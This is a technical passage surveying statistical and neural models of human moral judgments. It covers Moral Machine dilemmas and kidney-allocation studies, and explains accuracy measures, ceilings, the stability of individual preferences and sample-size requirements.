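Ratios between weights are more informative than the weights themselves, because changing the scale doesn't affect them. Weights of 0.9 for a child and 0.6 for an adult imply that respondents would be evenly split between saving two children and saving three adults. This prediction is only as reliable as the assumption that the value of saving a group is the sum of its members' weights.

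Noothigattu and colleagues raise this problem against the kidney study by Freedman and colleagues. In that study, the ratio of two patients' scores gives the odds that people prefer one to the other, and the algorithm breaks ties by adding up the scores of everyone who would get a kidney. Suppose young, middle-aged and old patients have scores of 9, 4 and 1. A set of swaps that helps a young and an old patient totals 10, so it beats a set that helps two middle-aged patients, which totals 8. On the utility scale, which is the logarithm of these scores, the totals are 2.2 and 2.8, so the second set wins. People compared only single patients, not pairs of patients, so their judgments can't show which total is right. The objection may not matter much for tie-breaking, since the exact scores made little difference in Freedman and colleagues' simulations.

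### Adding moral rules

A model that only counts characters treats a dilemma as a comparison of outcomes. But respondents may also follow rules about what a car may do to people, however many of them there are. Agrawal and colleagues tested how much such rules add by giving each side of the road this utility:

utility = (the sum of each character's weight × the number of that character) + (the sum of the weights of the rules that apply)

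The model has two rules. One penalizes a side if the car must swerve to save it, and the other penalizes a side if its pedestrians are crossing illegally. A rule either applies or doesn't, so five people crossing illegally incur the same penalty as one. The rest is ordinary logistic regression, with 22 weights.

On the 15.2 million judgments about an empty car and two groups of pedestrians, the two rules alone correctly predict 63.0 percent of held-out judgments. The twenty character weights alone predict 71.9 percent, and the rules and weights together predict 75.6 percent. Adding the rules improves predictions, but by much less than adding the character weights does.

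Agrawal and colleagues call the character-only model "utilitarian", after the theory that judges acts by their consequences, and the rules-only model "deontological", after the theory that judges acts by whether they follow moral rules. The label "utilitarian" is fairly loose, since the model gets much of its accuracy from valuing people unequally. In their earlier paper, on a slightly different sample, they also fitted a model with one weight shared by all people and another shared by all animals. It predicted 63.0 percent of judgments, compared with 73.2 percent for a model with a separate weight for each character type.

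### Individual weights from a shared group

A single model fitted to everyone's pooled answers has plenty of data but ignores differences between respondents, while a separate model for each respondent has only about a dozen answers to fit. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) used a hierarchical model as a compromise. It gives each respondent separate weights but assumes that all the weights come from a shared group distribution.

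They first reduce the number of weights by replacing the characters with more abstract features. A female doctor, for example, counts once towards "female" and once towards "doctor". This turns 24 recorded numbers into 18, and lets answers about old men and old women both contribute to a single weight for being old. Unlike Agrawal and colleagues' model, theirs counts the pedestrians who cross illegally, so three people crossing on a red light incur three times the penalty of one.

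The probability of each choice follows the logistic formula, with the respondent's own weights. The new part is an assumption about where respondent i's weights come from:

w_i ~ Normal(w_group, Σ)

The list w_group contains the group's average weights, which Kim and colleagues treat as the group's norms. The table Σ shows how widely people differ on each feature and which weights tend to go together. For example, people who value infants highly may also value pregnant women highly, so a respondent's answer about a pregnant woman gives some information about how they would treat an infant.

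Kim and colleagues then use Bayes' rule to work out the individual weights, the group averages and Σ together:

P(weights, group | answers) ∝ P(answers | weights) × P(weights | group) × P(group)

The first factor on the right is the likelihood, as before. The second makes weights less plausible the further they lie from the group's average, and the third is a starting assumption about the group. Kim and colleagues centre the average weights on zero and mildly favour a Σ with weak links between features.

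The model pulls each person's estimate towards the group's average, and pulls harder when the person has given less evidence. Suppose a group's average weight for children is 0.9, and people's weights typically differ from it by 0.3. One respondent's answers suggest a weight of 2.1, with a margin of error of 0.6. Combining the two gives an estimate of 1.14, because the group's distribution is four times as informative as the person's answers. With four times as many answers, the margin of error would fall to 0.3 and the estimate would rise to 1.5. Pulling estimates towards the average improves accuracy across the group, but it makes a person with unusual views look fairly typical until they have given enough answers to show otherwise.

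Kim and colleagues illustrate the model with 99 respondents from Denmark, who gave 1,287 answers. The model has 18 weights for each respondent, or 1,782 in total, plus 189 numbers that describe the group. There are more unknowns than answers, so without the shared distribution the estimates would be close to meaningless.

Kim and colleagues tested the hierarchical model by training it on the first eight judgments of each respondent in a sample and predicting the other five. They compared it with three simpler models: one with shared weights for characters, one with shared weights for abstract features, and one with individual weights but no group. The comparison showed that the abstract features, the individual differences and the group each improved the predictions. The model with no group didn't improve as the sample grew, because each person's weights depended only on that person's eight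 answers.

They also found support for the model in data they hadn't used to fit it. For 1,727 American respondents, they compared how long each person took to answer a dilemma with how far the model's predicted probability was from 50 percent. Respondents took longer when the prediction was closer to 50 percent, which would be surprising if the model were predicting the right answers for the wrong reasons.

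The assumption most likely to fail is that people's weights follow a single bell curve. If half a country wants to protect the old and the other half the young, the average weight for age will be near zero, and the model will pull its estimate for each person towards that average, even though it matches nobody's view. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger, 2020) compared a hierarchical model with a deep neural network on simulated populations of Moral Machine respondents. The network predicted better when the simulated people broke the hierarchical model's assumptions. Because the respondents were simulated, the result doesn't show how often real people break those assumptions.

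### A neural network

A neural network doesn't need the assumption that the effects of features add up. The one that Agrawal and colleagues used has 42 inputs: the counts of the twenty characters on the left, the same counts for the right, the side that the car is on and the state of the crossing signal. The inputs pass through three layers of 32 units in turn. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The logistic formula then turns a weighted sum of the third layer's outputs into a probability. The network has about 3,500 adjustable numbers.

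The zero cutoff lets the network represent combinations. In an invented example, a unit computes the number of children on one side, plus 1 if that side is crossing illegally, minus the number of adults there, minus 1. For a single child crossing illegally, the result is 1. If the child is crossing legally, or an adult is there too, the result is zero. Later layers can therefore treat an unaccompanied child who crosses illegally differently from any other child. A linear model can do this only if someone adds the combination as a feature beforehand.

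Like the choice model, the network is trained to maximize the likelihood of the recorded answers. But the network's likelihood isn't concave, so training from different starting points may lead to different solutions. The network also has to learn from examples that a girl on the left is worth as much as a girl on the right. As a result, it predicts worse than the choice models on small samples and outperforms them only with a large number of judgments.

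On the full data, the network outperforms the 22-weight model by only 1.2 percentage points. Agrawal and colleagues split the data by dilemma rather than by judgment, so the models had to predict answers to dilemmas that weren't in the training data.

| Model | Adjustable numbers | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two rules only | 2 | 63.0% |
| Characters only | 20 | 71.9% |
| Characters and rules | 22 | 75.6% |
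| The same, with six contrasts between groups | 28 | 76.0% |
| Final interpretable model | about 210 | 76.8% |
| Neural network | about 3,500 | 76.8% |

These are all individual accuracies, and their estimated upper bound is 80.4 percent. Fairly simple preferences seem to explain most of what is predictable in these data. If respondents' answers depended heavily on complicated combinations of features, a model that only adds up 22 numbers should have done far worse than the network.

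### Using the network to find missing rules

The 1.2 points are still interesting because they show that people react to something the 22-weight model leaves out. The network's parameters don't help much in finding it, so Agrawal and colleagues used the network's predictions instead to correct the simpler model.

The traditional way to improve a model, looking at the cases where it differs most from the data, works badly in a very large dataset. The average squared difference between a model's prediction and the data is the model's true squared error plus the variance of the noise, and among many thousands of dilemmas, those with the largest differences will mostly be the noisiest ones.

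The largest difference came from a dilemma in which a car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the data, 99.4 percent of 649 respondents chose to kill the four people. The choice model predicted 11.5 percent and the network 16.8 percent. Agrawal and colleagues looked up 44 similar dilemmas, in which the same kinds of people faced the same number of pets, and found that between 11.3 and 25.5 percent of respondents chose to kill the people.

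Agrawal and colleagues call the odd result noise, but chance alone can't explain it. If the true share were 17 percent, a sample of 649 people would rarely differ from it by more than 3 points, and this one differs by 82. Something probably went wrong in the recording, or someone gave the same answer hundreds of times. Similarly, in another dilemma, practically none of 1,124 respondents chose an outcome that the network predicted 44 percent would choose. A researcher who trusted the raw data might have proposed a moral principle to explain results that probably came from faulty data collection.

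Agrawal and colleagues instead look for the largest differences between the simple model's predictions and the network's. The network has learned from thousands of similar dilemmas, so one corrupted result has little effect on its prediction. They call the procedure "scientific regret minimization" because a researcher should regret only the errors that a better model shows were avoidable. The procedure requires the network's predictions to be closer to the truth than the raw data are. They could not check this directly, so they took the network's higher accuracy as a sign that they had enough data.

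The largest of these differences occurred when a car is heading for a person who is crossing illegally and can swerve to hit an animal that is crossing legally. In one such case, 30 percent of 2,541 respondents chose to kill the person. The network predicted 27 percent and the choice model 70 percent. The invented weights from the start of this section show how such an error arises. No single weight is absurd, but the penalties for crossing illegally and for swerving add up to more than the value of an adult, who scores 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = −0.2. If a dog has a weight of 0.1, the model gives the dog a 57 percent chance of being saved.

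Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a rule that favours people in dilemmas that set them against animals. They found a similar pattern for old against young. The Moral Machine's designers had built six contrasts into their dilemmas, including these two, so the researchers added the other four as well. Accuracy rose to 76.0 percent. They then repeated the procedure three times, adding finer contrasts, such as doctors against other people, and combinations of contrasts with the crossing signal and the car's lane. After the last round, the interpretable model was as accurate as the network.

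For comparison, the researchers tried an automatic search that started with 1,562 features made from combinations of characters and rules, and repeatedly discarded those that the data didn't clearly support. The resulting model had 181 features and an accuracy of 75.8 percent, which was worse than the model with six well-chosen contrasts added by hand. A contrast such as "all the characters on one side are human and all those on the other are animals" depends on all twenty character types, so a search through groups of two or three can't find it.

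Agrawal and colleagues describe their final model as entirely interpretable, and one can trace every prediction through its weights. But there are about 210 overlapping weights, and few of them mean much on their own. For example, a man has a weight of 0.339 and a dog 0.333, and most of the preference for the man comes from a separate weight of 1.034 for people against animals. Several smaller weights adjust that preference for the lane and the signal.

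The method is also limited to what the network has learned from the same visitors and the same kinds of dilemma. If the visitors share a bias, or the pictures omit something important, the network and the simple model will agree, and comparing them won't reveal the problem.

### Testing the new rules on new people

Searching a large dataset for patterns tends to turn up some that aren't real, so Agrawal and colleagues tested three of the patterns they found in new experiments. They announced their predictions in advance and recruited 2,086 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw 28 dilemmas, five of which were attention checks.

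The first experiment tested whether the rule in favour of people covers criminals. Participants chose between saving a dog and saving a man, who was either a criminal, homeless, old or ordinary. They saved the criminal 63 to 78 percent of the time, depending on the lane and the signal, and the other men 79 to 91 percent of the time. All 18 comparisons were statistically significant. The original Moral Machine visitors saved the criminal only 37 to 56 percent of the time. Both groups saved the criminal less often than the other men, but the size of that gap and the general level of sympathy differed between the groups.

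The second experiment concerned children who cross illegally. Moral Machine visitors saved a lone child in this position over an old person about 64 to 72 percent of the time. When the same kind of adult joined each side, they saved the child's side only 52 to 61 percent of the time. A linear model can't reproduce this drop, because adding the same person to both sides leaves the difference in utility unchanged. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people don't hold young children responsible for breaking the law, but stop being lenient when an adult is with them.

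The results were weaker than in the first experiment. Three of the four predicted effects were significant, but so was one of eight effects predicted to be absent. The preprint's supplementary figures, as labelled, also show participants saving illegally crossing children more often when an adult was with them, while its text reports the opposite. The most likely explanation is that someone swapped two column headings, since the figures for the original data match the text. Until someone checks this against the raw data, the experiment provides only modest support for the rule.

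In the third experiment, there was either no crossing signal or a signal that showed who was crossing legally. When the car was heading for a woman or an athlete and there was no signal, participants treated the pedestrian as halfway between law-abiding and not. But when it was heading for a man, with a woman in the other lane, they saved the man 14 percent of the time without a signal, against an average of 25 percent with one. The result was similar for large people with athletes in the other lane. All eight predictions held. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt only to those they already want to save, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

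### Models closer to human reasoning

Equally accurate models may not reach their answers the way people do. In interviews about kidney allocation, some participants cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others counted the features that favoured each patient. A linear model has to represent the first group's judgments with a fixed bonus for each dependent, so it exaggerates the difference between one dependent and three.

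Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, propose a model with two stages. First, an editing rule transforms each feature, for example by ignoring it, by treating every number above zero alike, or by making each extra unit count for less. Then a fixed rule combines the edited features and compares the options. In its simplest form, the model is:

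P(A over B) = F(the sum, over all features, of h(A's value) − h(B's value))

Each feature has its own editing function h. If every h is a straight line, the model reduces to the linear choice model, in its logistic or normal form depending on F.

Cousins and colleagues derive the formula from four conditions. The order in which a person sees the options shouldn't affect the choice. The probability of choosing A over C should follow from the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C. Every probability between 0 and 1 should occur for some pair of options. And the effect of changing two features at once should follow from the effects of changing each separately. They don't expect the last condition to always hold, so they also allow a version in which one feature determines how a person edits the others.

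Fitted separately to each person, the model predicted 90 percent of held-out answers in two studies of kidney allocation, one with 15 people and the other with 40. Ordinary logistic regression predicted 90 percent in the first study and 89 percent in the second. A neural network reached 89 and 86 percent, and a decision tree, which predicts answers through a series of yes-or-no questions, reached 83 and 79 percent. The new model's one-point advantage over logistic regression in the second study is small, since accuracy typically varied by five or six points between participants, so accuracy alone doesn't justify choosing the new model.

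The case for the two-stage model rests on what its fitted functions show rather than on its accuracy. For one participant, it made a large difference whether a patient had one dependent or none, but a second dependent added little. The years of life that a patient would gain mattered only if the patient had no dependents. The two-stage model predicted 78 percent of this participant's answers and logistic regression predicted 76 percent, but the logistic regression weights showed neither of these patterns.

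A curve that looks like a human habit may be an accident of fitting, so Cousins and colleagues also simulated decision-makers whose rules they knew. One of these gave a patient a point for having any dependents and another for having waited more than six years, among other things, and the fitted functions showed jumps in about the right places. This is good evidence that the method can find such habits in people who have them, at least with the thousand comparisons that each simulated person supplied. Cousins and colleagues leave it to future user studies to test whether real participants would recognise the fitted rules as their own.

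## Measuring accuracy and estimating its ceiling

A score such as "90 percent of held-out answers" depends on which answers the researchers held out, how they scored the predictions and how predictable the respondents were.

### What to hold out

The simplest way to measure accuracy is to test the model on a random share of the judgments, held out from training. Other people's answers to the same dilemmas usually stay in the training data, so a model can score well by memorizing them. On the Moral Machine's gender dilemmas, which repeat the same groupings many times, a table of past answers would do about as well as any model that ignores who is answering. But the table couldn't predict answers to a dilemma that nobody had faced.

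Holding out whole dilemmas removes this shortcut. Because some dilemmas had far more answers than others, Agrawal and colleagues sorted the dilemmas by number of answers, grouped them in fives, and put four from each group in the training data and one in the test. A test dilemma may still differ from a training dilemma by just one character or the car's lane, so the test measures only how well a model handles new cases of a familiar kind.

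Holding out all the answers from some people tests whether the results carry over to people who never answered. This makes little difference to a model with one set of weights for everybody, as long as the held-out people resemble those in the training data. It is a hard test for a personalized model, which has no answers from the new person to learn from. Kim and colleagues' hierarchical model, for example, would have to use the group's average. They instead tested it on further answers from people in the training data.

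The right split between training and test data depends on what the system will do. A self-driving car will face new dilemmas and affect people who never took the survey, so its designers should test it on new dilemmas judged by new people. If a program votes on behalf of a charity's staff, and each of them has already answered a hundred questions, testing it on their answers to new questions is enough. If the program will run for years, the test answers should also be more recent than the training answers.

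### Four measures

Suppose a hundred people answer each of three dilemmas, and they split 90 to 10, 70 to 30 and 55 to 45. A model that always names the more common answer has a majority accuracy of 100 percent. It predicts 90 + 70 + 55 = 215 of the 300 judgments correctly, so its individual accuracy is 71.7 percent.

No model that ignores who is answering can do better. Such a model has to treat all hundred respondents to a dilemma alike, so predicting the less common answer can only lower its score. A model that imitates the crowd by giving the common answer 90 percent of the time in the 90/10 dilemma is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of the time, rather than 90. Doing this in all three dilemmas gives an individual accuracy of 63.5 percent. A flawless model can therefore have mediocre individual accuracy on divisive questions, and a model whose answers vary as people's do scores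 lower still.

Majority accuracy has the opposite fault, since a model can score 100 percent while getting 85 of the 300 answers wrong. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes a stricter method called disagreement deconvolution, which compares a model's predictions with each person's own stable opinion instead of a single "correct" label. Scores fell when researchers used it, in some cases drastically. Majority accuracy also requires many answers per question. If only ten people answer the 55/45 dilemma, their majority answer matches the population's only about 62 percent of the time, counting ties as half, so a perfect model would appear to get more than a third of such dilemmas wrong.

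Area under the curve, or AUC, measures how well a model ranks cases. If one judgment is drawn at random from those in which the respondent chose the left option, and another from those in which the respondent chose the right, the AUC is the probability that the model gave "left" a higher chance in the first, with ties counting half. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5. AUC can improve when accuracy doesn't, because accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses 50 percent. When Agrawal and colleagues added two-way combinations of features to their interpretable model, its accuracy stayed at 76.4 percent but its AUC rose from 0.825 to 0.829.

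However, AUC is hard to compare between datasets because it depends partly on which answer is on the left. In the three-dilemma example, a model with exactly the right probabilities has an AUC of 0.69 if the more common answer is always on the left. Swapping the two sides of the 70/30 dilemma raises the AUC to 0.77, even though the people and the model are the same.

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match what people do, so that about 70 percent of respondents choose an option when the model gives it a 70 percent chance. Accuracy and AUC don't measure calibration. Doubling every utility in a logistic model leaves both unchanged, but turns a predicted 90 percent into 99 percent. Calibration matters in a system that refers close cases to a human. Agrawal and colleagues checked their network's calibration separately, because neural networks are often badly calibrated even when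 their AUC is good.

Good calibration isn't enough either. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* that a model that always gives the same probability can be perfectly calibrated. In the three dilemmas, a model could give the more common answer a 71.7 percent chance every time. It would be calibrated because it would be right 71.7 percent of the time, but it couldn't distinguish a near-consensus from a narrow majority.

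### Estimating the ceiling

The 71.7 percent in the example is an accuracy ceiling. If a share p of the population would choose the left option, the best possible prediction is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. So:

ceiling = the average of max(p, 1 − p) over all the judgments in the test

Statisticians call the remaining share, here 28.3 percent, the Bayes error. The ceiling depends on the mix of questions. If eight in ten judgments came from the 90/10 dilemma and one in ten from each of the others, the ceiling would rise to 84.5 percent, even if nobody's opinion changed.

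In practice, nobody knows p. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) proposed estimating the Bayes error directly from the shares of people who gave each answer, but a small sample exaggerates how much people agree. If only one person has answered a dilemma, the observed agreement is 100 percent, even if the population is evenly split. Ushio and colleagues proved that such estimates never overstate the Bayes error on average, so they tend to make the ceiling too high. With m answers to a dilemma, the average excess is at most:

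p(1 − p) / (m × |2p − 1|)

With ten answers, the bound on the excess is about 1 percentage point for the 90/10 dilemma and 25 points for the 55/45 one. The actual excess for the 55/45 dilemma is about 8 points, so the bound is loose, but it correctly shows that close votes cause most of the excess.

Researchers can avoid this exaggeration by building a table of the more common answers from some people and scoring it on others. The result then errs in the opposite direction, because a table built from a few answers sometimes names the wrong option. For the 55/45 dilemma, whose true ceiling is 55 percent, the two methods give these averages:

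| Answers used to build the table | Scored on the same answers | Scored on new answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 50.5% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 51.2% |
| 100 | 55.8% | 53.4% |
| 1,000 | 55.0% | 55.0% |

On average, the true ceiling lies between the two scores, so reporting both shows how far to trust the estimate.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), which deals with emotion labels rather than moral judgments, also splits the people who answered each question into two groups. One group's answers are used to estimate the ceiling, and the other group's are used to score the model. According to the paper, a model score that is still above the ceiling should be read not as proof that the model is superhuman, but as a sign that the estimate is too low, that test answers have leaked into the training data, or that the score and the ceiling were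 calculated by different procedures.

### The 80.4 percent bound

Agrawal and colleagues calculated their upper bound of 80.4 percent by predicting each dilemma's judgments from its own answers and scoring the predictions on those same answers. They note that this figure, unlike the others in their comparison, is not out-of-sample. This method overestimates the ceiling when few people answered a dilemma, as in the middle column of the table above. Their neural network predicted 76.8 percent of judgments on held-out dilemmas, and a model can't reliably exceed the true ceiling, so the ceiling is probably between 77 and 80 percent.

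Faulty data can also inflate the bound. On the apparently corrupted dilemma with four people and four pets, the lookup table scores 99.4 percent and the network 0.6 percent. Building the table from half of the answers and scoring it on the other half wouldn't correct this, because both halves contain the same fault.

A ceiling is useful because it shows how much of the possible improvement a model has achieved. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, call this share the model's completeness. In terms of accuracy, it is:

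completeness = (model − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

With random guessing as the baseline, the network's completeness is (76.8 − 50) / (80.4 − 50), or 88 percent, and it would be higher with a lower ceiling. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a leading theory of how people value money lotteries was 95 percent complete, but the best model they tested of how people try to produce random sequences was only 24 percent complete. They estimated the ceilings with lookup tables scored on held-out answers. This works only with many answers to each distinct question, which many of the Moral Machine's random dilemmas don't have.

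A better model of the same features may help a lot when completeness is low, but when it is high, Fudenberg and colleagues recommend looking for new features. The respondent's identity is an obvious candidate for the Moral Machine.

### Predicting one person

How much a personalized model could improve accuracy depends on why people split 55/45 on a question. If each person holds a firm view, a model given those views could predict every answer. If everyone wavers between the two answers, accuracy is still limited to 55 percent. Researchers have to ask the same people again to find out which is the case.

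In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked people which of two patients should get a kidney. They ran two studies, each with up to ten sessions over two weeks and 60 pairs of imaginary patients per session. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order. The smaller study showed these pairs once per session and the larger one twice. The analysis covers people who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in the smaller study and 52 in the larger.

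When nearly everyone agreed on a question, participants gave their own usual answer about 99 percent of the time. On the larger study's three divisive questions, they did so 86 to 88 percent of the time. Only 5 of the 52 participants were perfectly consistent on all six questions.

On the most divisive question, the answers split 53 to 47, so a model that ignores who is answering could predict at most 53 percent of them. A model that knew each participant's usual answer could predict 86 percent. Participants' inconsistency would keep it from doing better, unless their changes of answer followed some pattern. The 86 percent figure is slightly too high, because the usual answer is the one a participant gave more often. Someone who answered by coin flip all twenty times would appear 59 percent consistent on average.

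The changes don't look like careless clicks. The larger study asked participants to confirm every choice, and on the repeated questions they went back less than 2 percent of the time. They also took longer over their unusual answers, averaging 13.7 seconds on the most divisive question, compared with 9.1 seconds for their usual ones. People changed their answers more often when their own fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. This is awkward for researchers because close calls also show most precisely where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

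Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and measured how often the models agreed across all possible pairs of patients, nearly six million in the larger study. For comparison, they did the same with simulated answers from a fixed rule. In the larger study, this rule favoured whoever had waited longer, then whoever had more elderly dependents, and so on. The table shows the average agreement between random forests, models that combine many decision trees.

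| Models compared | Smaller study | Larger study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Fixed rule, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Different people, all sessions | 75.2% | 73.4% |

Even the models of the simulated fixed rule disagreed 11 to 12 percent of the time, because one session's answers don't fully determine a model. In the larger study, inconsistency or change would therefore explain only about 9 of the 20 percentage points of disagreement within a person. This estimate is rough, since real people's rules may be harder to learn than the simulated one.

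People agreed with their own earlier models only about six points more than with other people's, which Boerstler and colleagues call surprising. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models used to compare different people were trained on all of each person's sessions and so had much more data. With one session per model, different people's models would probably have agreed less, widening the gap.

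### A changed view or an inconsistent one

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study, with up to five sessions per participant and eight features per patient. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three valid sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated questions 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the question.

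These percentages don't show whether a person changed their view or answered inconsistently. Suppose two people answer the same question ten times. One chooses patient A five times and then patient B five times, while the other alternates between them. Both are 50 percent consistent, but the first person has more plausibly changed their mind. Asking the question twice in one session helps, because a lasting change between sessions can't explain different answers within the same session.

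Keswani and colleagues looked for lasting change by fitting a separate model to each of a person's sessions. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed. If people were merely inconsistent, the gap between sessions shouldn't matter, so this is some evidence of real change. But the correlation was weak (−0.12), and five sessions took only about eight days on average, so the study can't show how moral views change over years.

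The researchers then divided participants at the median by how consistent their repeated answers were and, separately, by how well their models agreed from session to session. They found 147 people who were stable on both measures and 153 who were unstable on both. The people with consistent answers tended to rely more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. Those who were unstable on both measures used many features throughout and kept changing how much weight they gave each one.

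When a separate neural network was fitted to each person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. Part of this gap results from how stability was measured, because people whose answers are hard to model also tend to have session models that disagree. A version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's pooled answers had a gap of only 5 points, but it made more errors than the personal models in every group.

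For people who were unstable on both measures, the personal models' error rate also rose with the number of questions since training when the training data came from session one, three or four. For session two, the trend fell just short of statistical significance. Accuracy measured on the day of training can therefore overestimate a model's accuracy in later use.

If a person's answers differ because they have changed their view, retraining should give more weight to recent answers. Otherwise the model will average their current view with one they have abandoned. If the person is only inconsistent, retraining should use all the answers and a method that tolerates noise, because favouring recent answers would discard useful data.

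Choices alone often don't show whether a person's earlier or later answers are the better guide to their views. Someone who comes to rely on one feature may have worked out what matters to them, which favors the later answers, or may be tired and taking a shortcut, which favors the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices.

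Neither kind of retraining would help if, as Flanigan and Si suggest, forced comparisons make some people with settled priorities look inconsistent.

### Judging a reported accuracy

Four checks are enough to interpret most reported accuracies. The neural network's 76.8 percent on the Moral Machine serves as an example.

1. **Find out what the model predicted.** It may have predicted single judgments, majorities or, as with Noothigattu and colleagues' 98.2 percent, the output of other models. The network predicted single judgments.
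2. **Check what the researchers held out.** The network faced new dilemmas, but from the same website and of the same kind as those in its training data.
3. **Compare the score with the right ceiling.** For a model that ignores who is answering, the limit comes from disagreement between people. For a personalized model, it comes from each person's inconsistency, which researchers can measure only by repeating questions. The network's ceiling is at most about 80 percent, and probably lower.
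4. **Compare the score with a simple baseline.** Against random guessing, the network achieves 88 percent of the possible gain. Against the 22-weight choice model, which scores 75.6 percent, it achieves 1.2 of a possible 4.8 points, or 25 percent.

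## How accuracy changes with the number of judgments

Agrawal and colleagues' neural network reached 76.8 percent accuracy after training on about 12 million judgments, far more than most projects can collect. A learning curve plots accuracy on held-out data against the amount of training data. It shows how much accuracy a project would lose with only ten thousand judgments, and comparing it with a simpler model's curve shows whether that model would do better with so little data.

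### Error and sample size in theory

If a choice model has the right form for the people it describes and only its d weights are unknown, the typical error in those weights after n judgments is roughly proportional to √(d/n). Collecting four times as many judgments therefore halves the error, as it does the margin of error in an opinion poll.

Log loss measures how much these errors hurt the predictions. It is the average, over held-out judgments, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the respondent's actual answer. A model that always gives 50 percent has a log loss of 0.693, and better models have a lower one. Compared with the true weights, fitted weights raise the log loss by about:

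extra log loss ≈ d / (2n)

Each weight adds 1/(2n) to the loss, no matter how much can be learned about it from the questions. If little can be learned, the error in the weight is large, but the weight also has little effect on the answers to questions of that kind.

How quickly accuracy improves depends on whether the test compares the model's choices with individual judgments or with the choices the true weights imply. A fitted model's choices differ from those the true weights imply mostly in nearly tied dilemmas. Respondents choose each option about equally often in these dilemmas, so picking the wrong one barely lowers accuracy on individual judgments. The mistake counts in full when the test uses the choices the true weights imply, which researchers know only in simulations.

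The table gives approximate figures for an invented model with 22 weights. Differences in utility follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.33, so even the true weights predict only about 72 percent of judgments. The figures are slightly optimistic because they assume every judgment is as informative as a close call.

| Judgments | Extra log loss | Dilemmas where the model departs from the true weights | Individual accuracy lost |
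| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 7.0% | 0.66 points |
| 4,000 | 0.003 | 3.5% | 0.16 points |
| 16,000 | 0.001 | 1.8% | 0.04 points |

Quadrupling the number of judgments halves the disagreement with the true weights but cuts the loss of individual accuracy to a quarter of its previous size. After a thousand judgments, this model is already within a point of the best accuracy it can reach.

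All of this assumes that the model has the right form. In their 2024 simulations of active selection, Keswani and colleagues fitted linear models to the answers of respondents who followed short chains of if-then rules. With more answers, such a model could at best reach the closest linear approximation of the rules, which still made many errors.

The judgments also have to be independent. Fourteen answers from one person all reflect that person's peculiarities, so they improve a pooled model less than fourteen answers from different people would.

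Accuracy also depends on which pairs of items are compared. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) analyses how to choose the pairs when the number of comparisons is fixed, and shows that the error depends on how well the comparisons connect the items. If a survey compared people only with people and animals only with animals, even unlimited answers couldn't place people and animals on one scale.

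Each answer to a lopsided question provides less information. If a share p of respondents would choose the left option, the information in one answer is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for an even split, 0.09 for 90 to 10 and about 0.01 for 99 to 1, so a 99-to-1 question needs about 25 times as many answers as an evenly split one to provide the same information. Mathematical guarantees therefore get worse as the range of utilities grows. For the Bradley-Terry model, a constant in the error bound in *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) rises from 8.4 if all utilities lie between −1 and 1 to 55.6 if they lie between −2 and 2.

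Some of that pessimism comes from loose bounds in earlier proofs. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) gives a lower requirement for how many times people must compare each pair of items to get reliable estimates, when the items' utilities follow a bell curve. An earlier theorem's requirement grows like e^(8√log d) × log d, where d is the number of items, while the newer one grows like (log d)^(5/2). With 20 items, the first expression is about 3 million and the second about 16. Both leave out constants, so neither is an actual sample size, but a researcher relying on the older theorem could have wrongly concluded that collecting enough data was infeasible.

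*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) shows that no method can beat the basic rate. For the Thurstone model with bounded utilities, the squared error of the best possible method is between 0.0008 and 5 times d/n, before adjustments for noise and for the range of utilities. These bounds establish how the error shrinks, but they are too far apart to use for deciding how many judgments to buy, so researchers also need measured learning curves.

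### Fourteen answers from one person

A model of one Moral Machine visitor is fitted to about 14 comparisons and has 22 weights, not counting the redundant total. For these values, the formula d/(2n) gives an extra log loss of 0.79. This is more than the entire log loss of always predicting 50 percent, which is 0.69, and suggests that the formula no longer applies.

This happens because 14 answers barely restrict 22 weights. A model fits all the answers if the chosen option has the higher utility every time. Requiring its utility to be exactly 1 higher in each comparison gives 14 linear equations with 22 unknowns, which have a solution for any set of answers unless the features of some comparisons happen to be combinations of the others. The model could therefore fit even coin-flip answers perfectly. If features vary freely, some set of weights is certain to do so for up to 22 comparisons,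 and there is still an even chance that one exists at 44. When the fit is perfect, the likelihood has no maximum.

Two papers from 2026 avoid the problem by changing what they model. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats each country as a single voter with 24 weights and drops countries with fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios, leaving 137 countries. At that minimum, d/(2n) is 0.012, so the cut-off is sensible. But the weights describe a country's pooled answers and may not fit any individual there.

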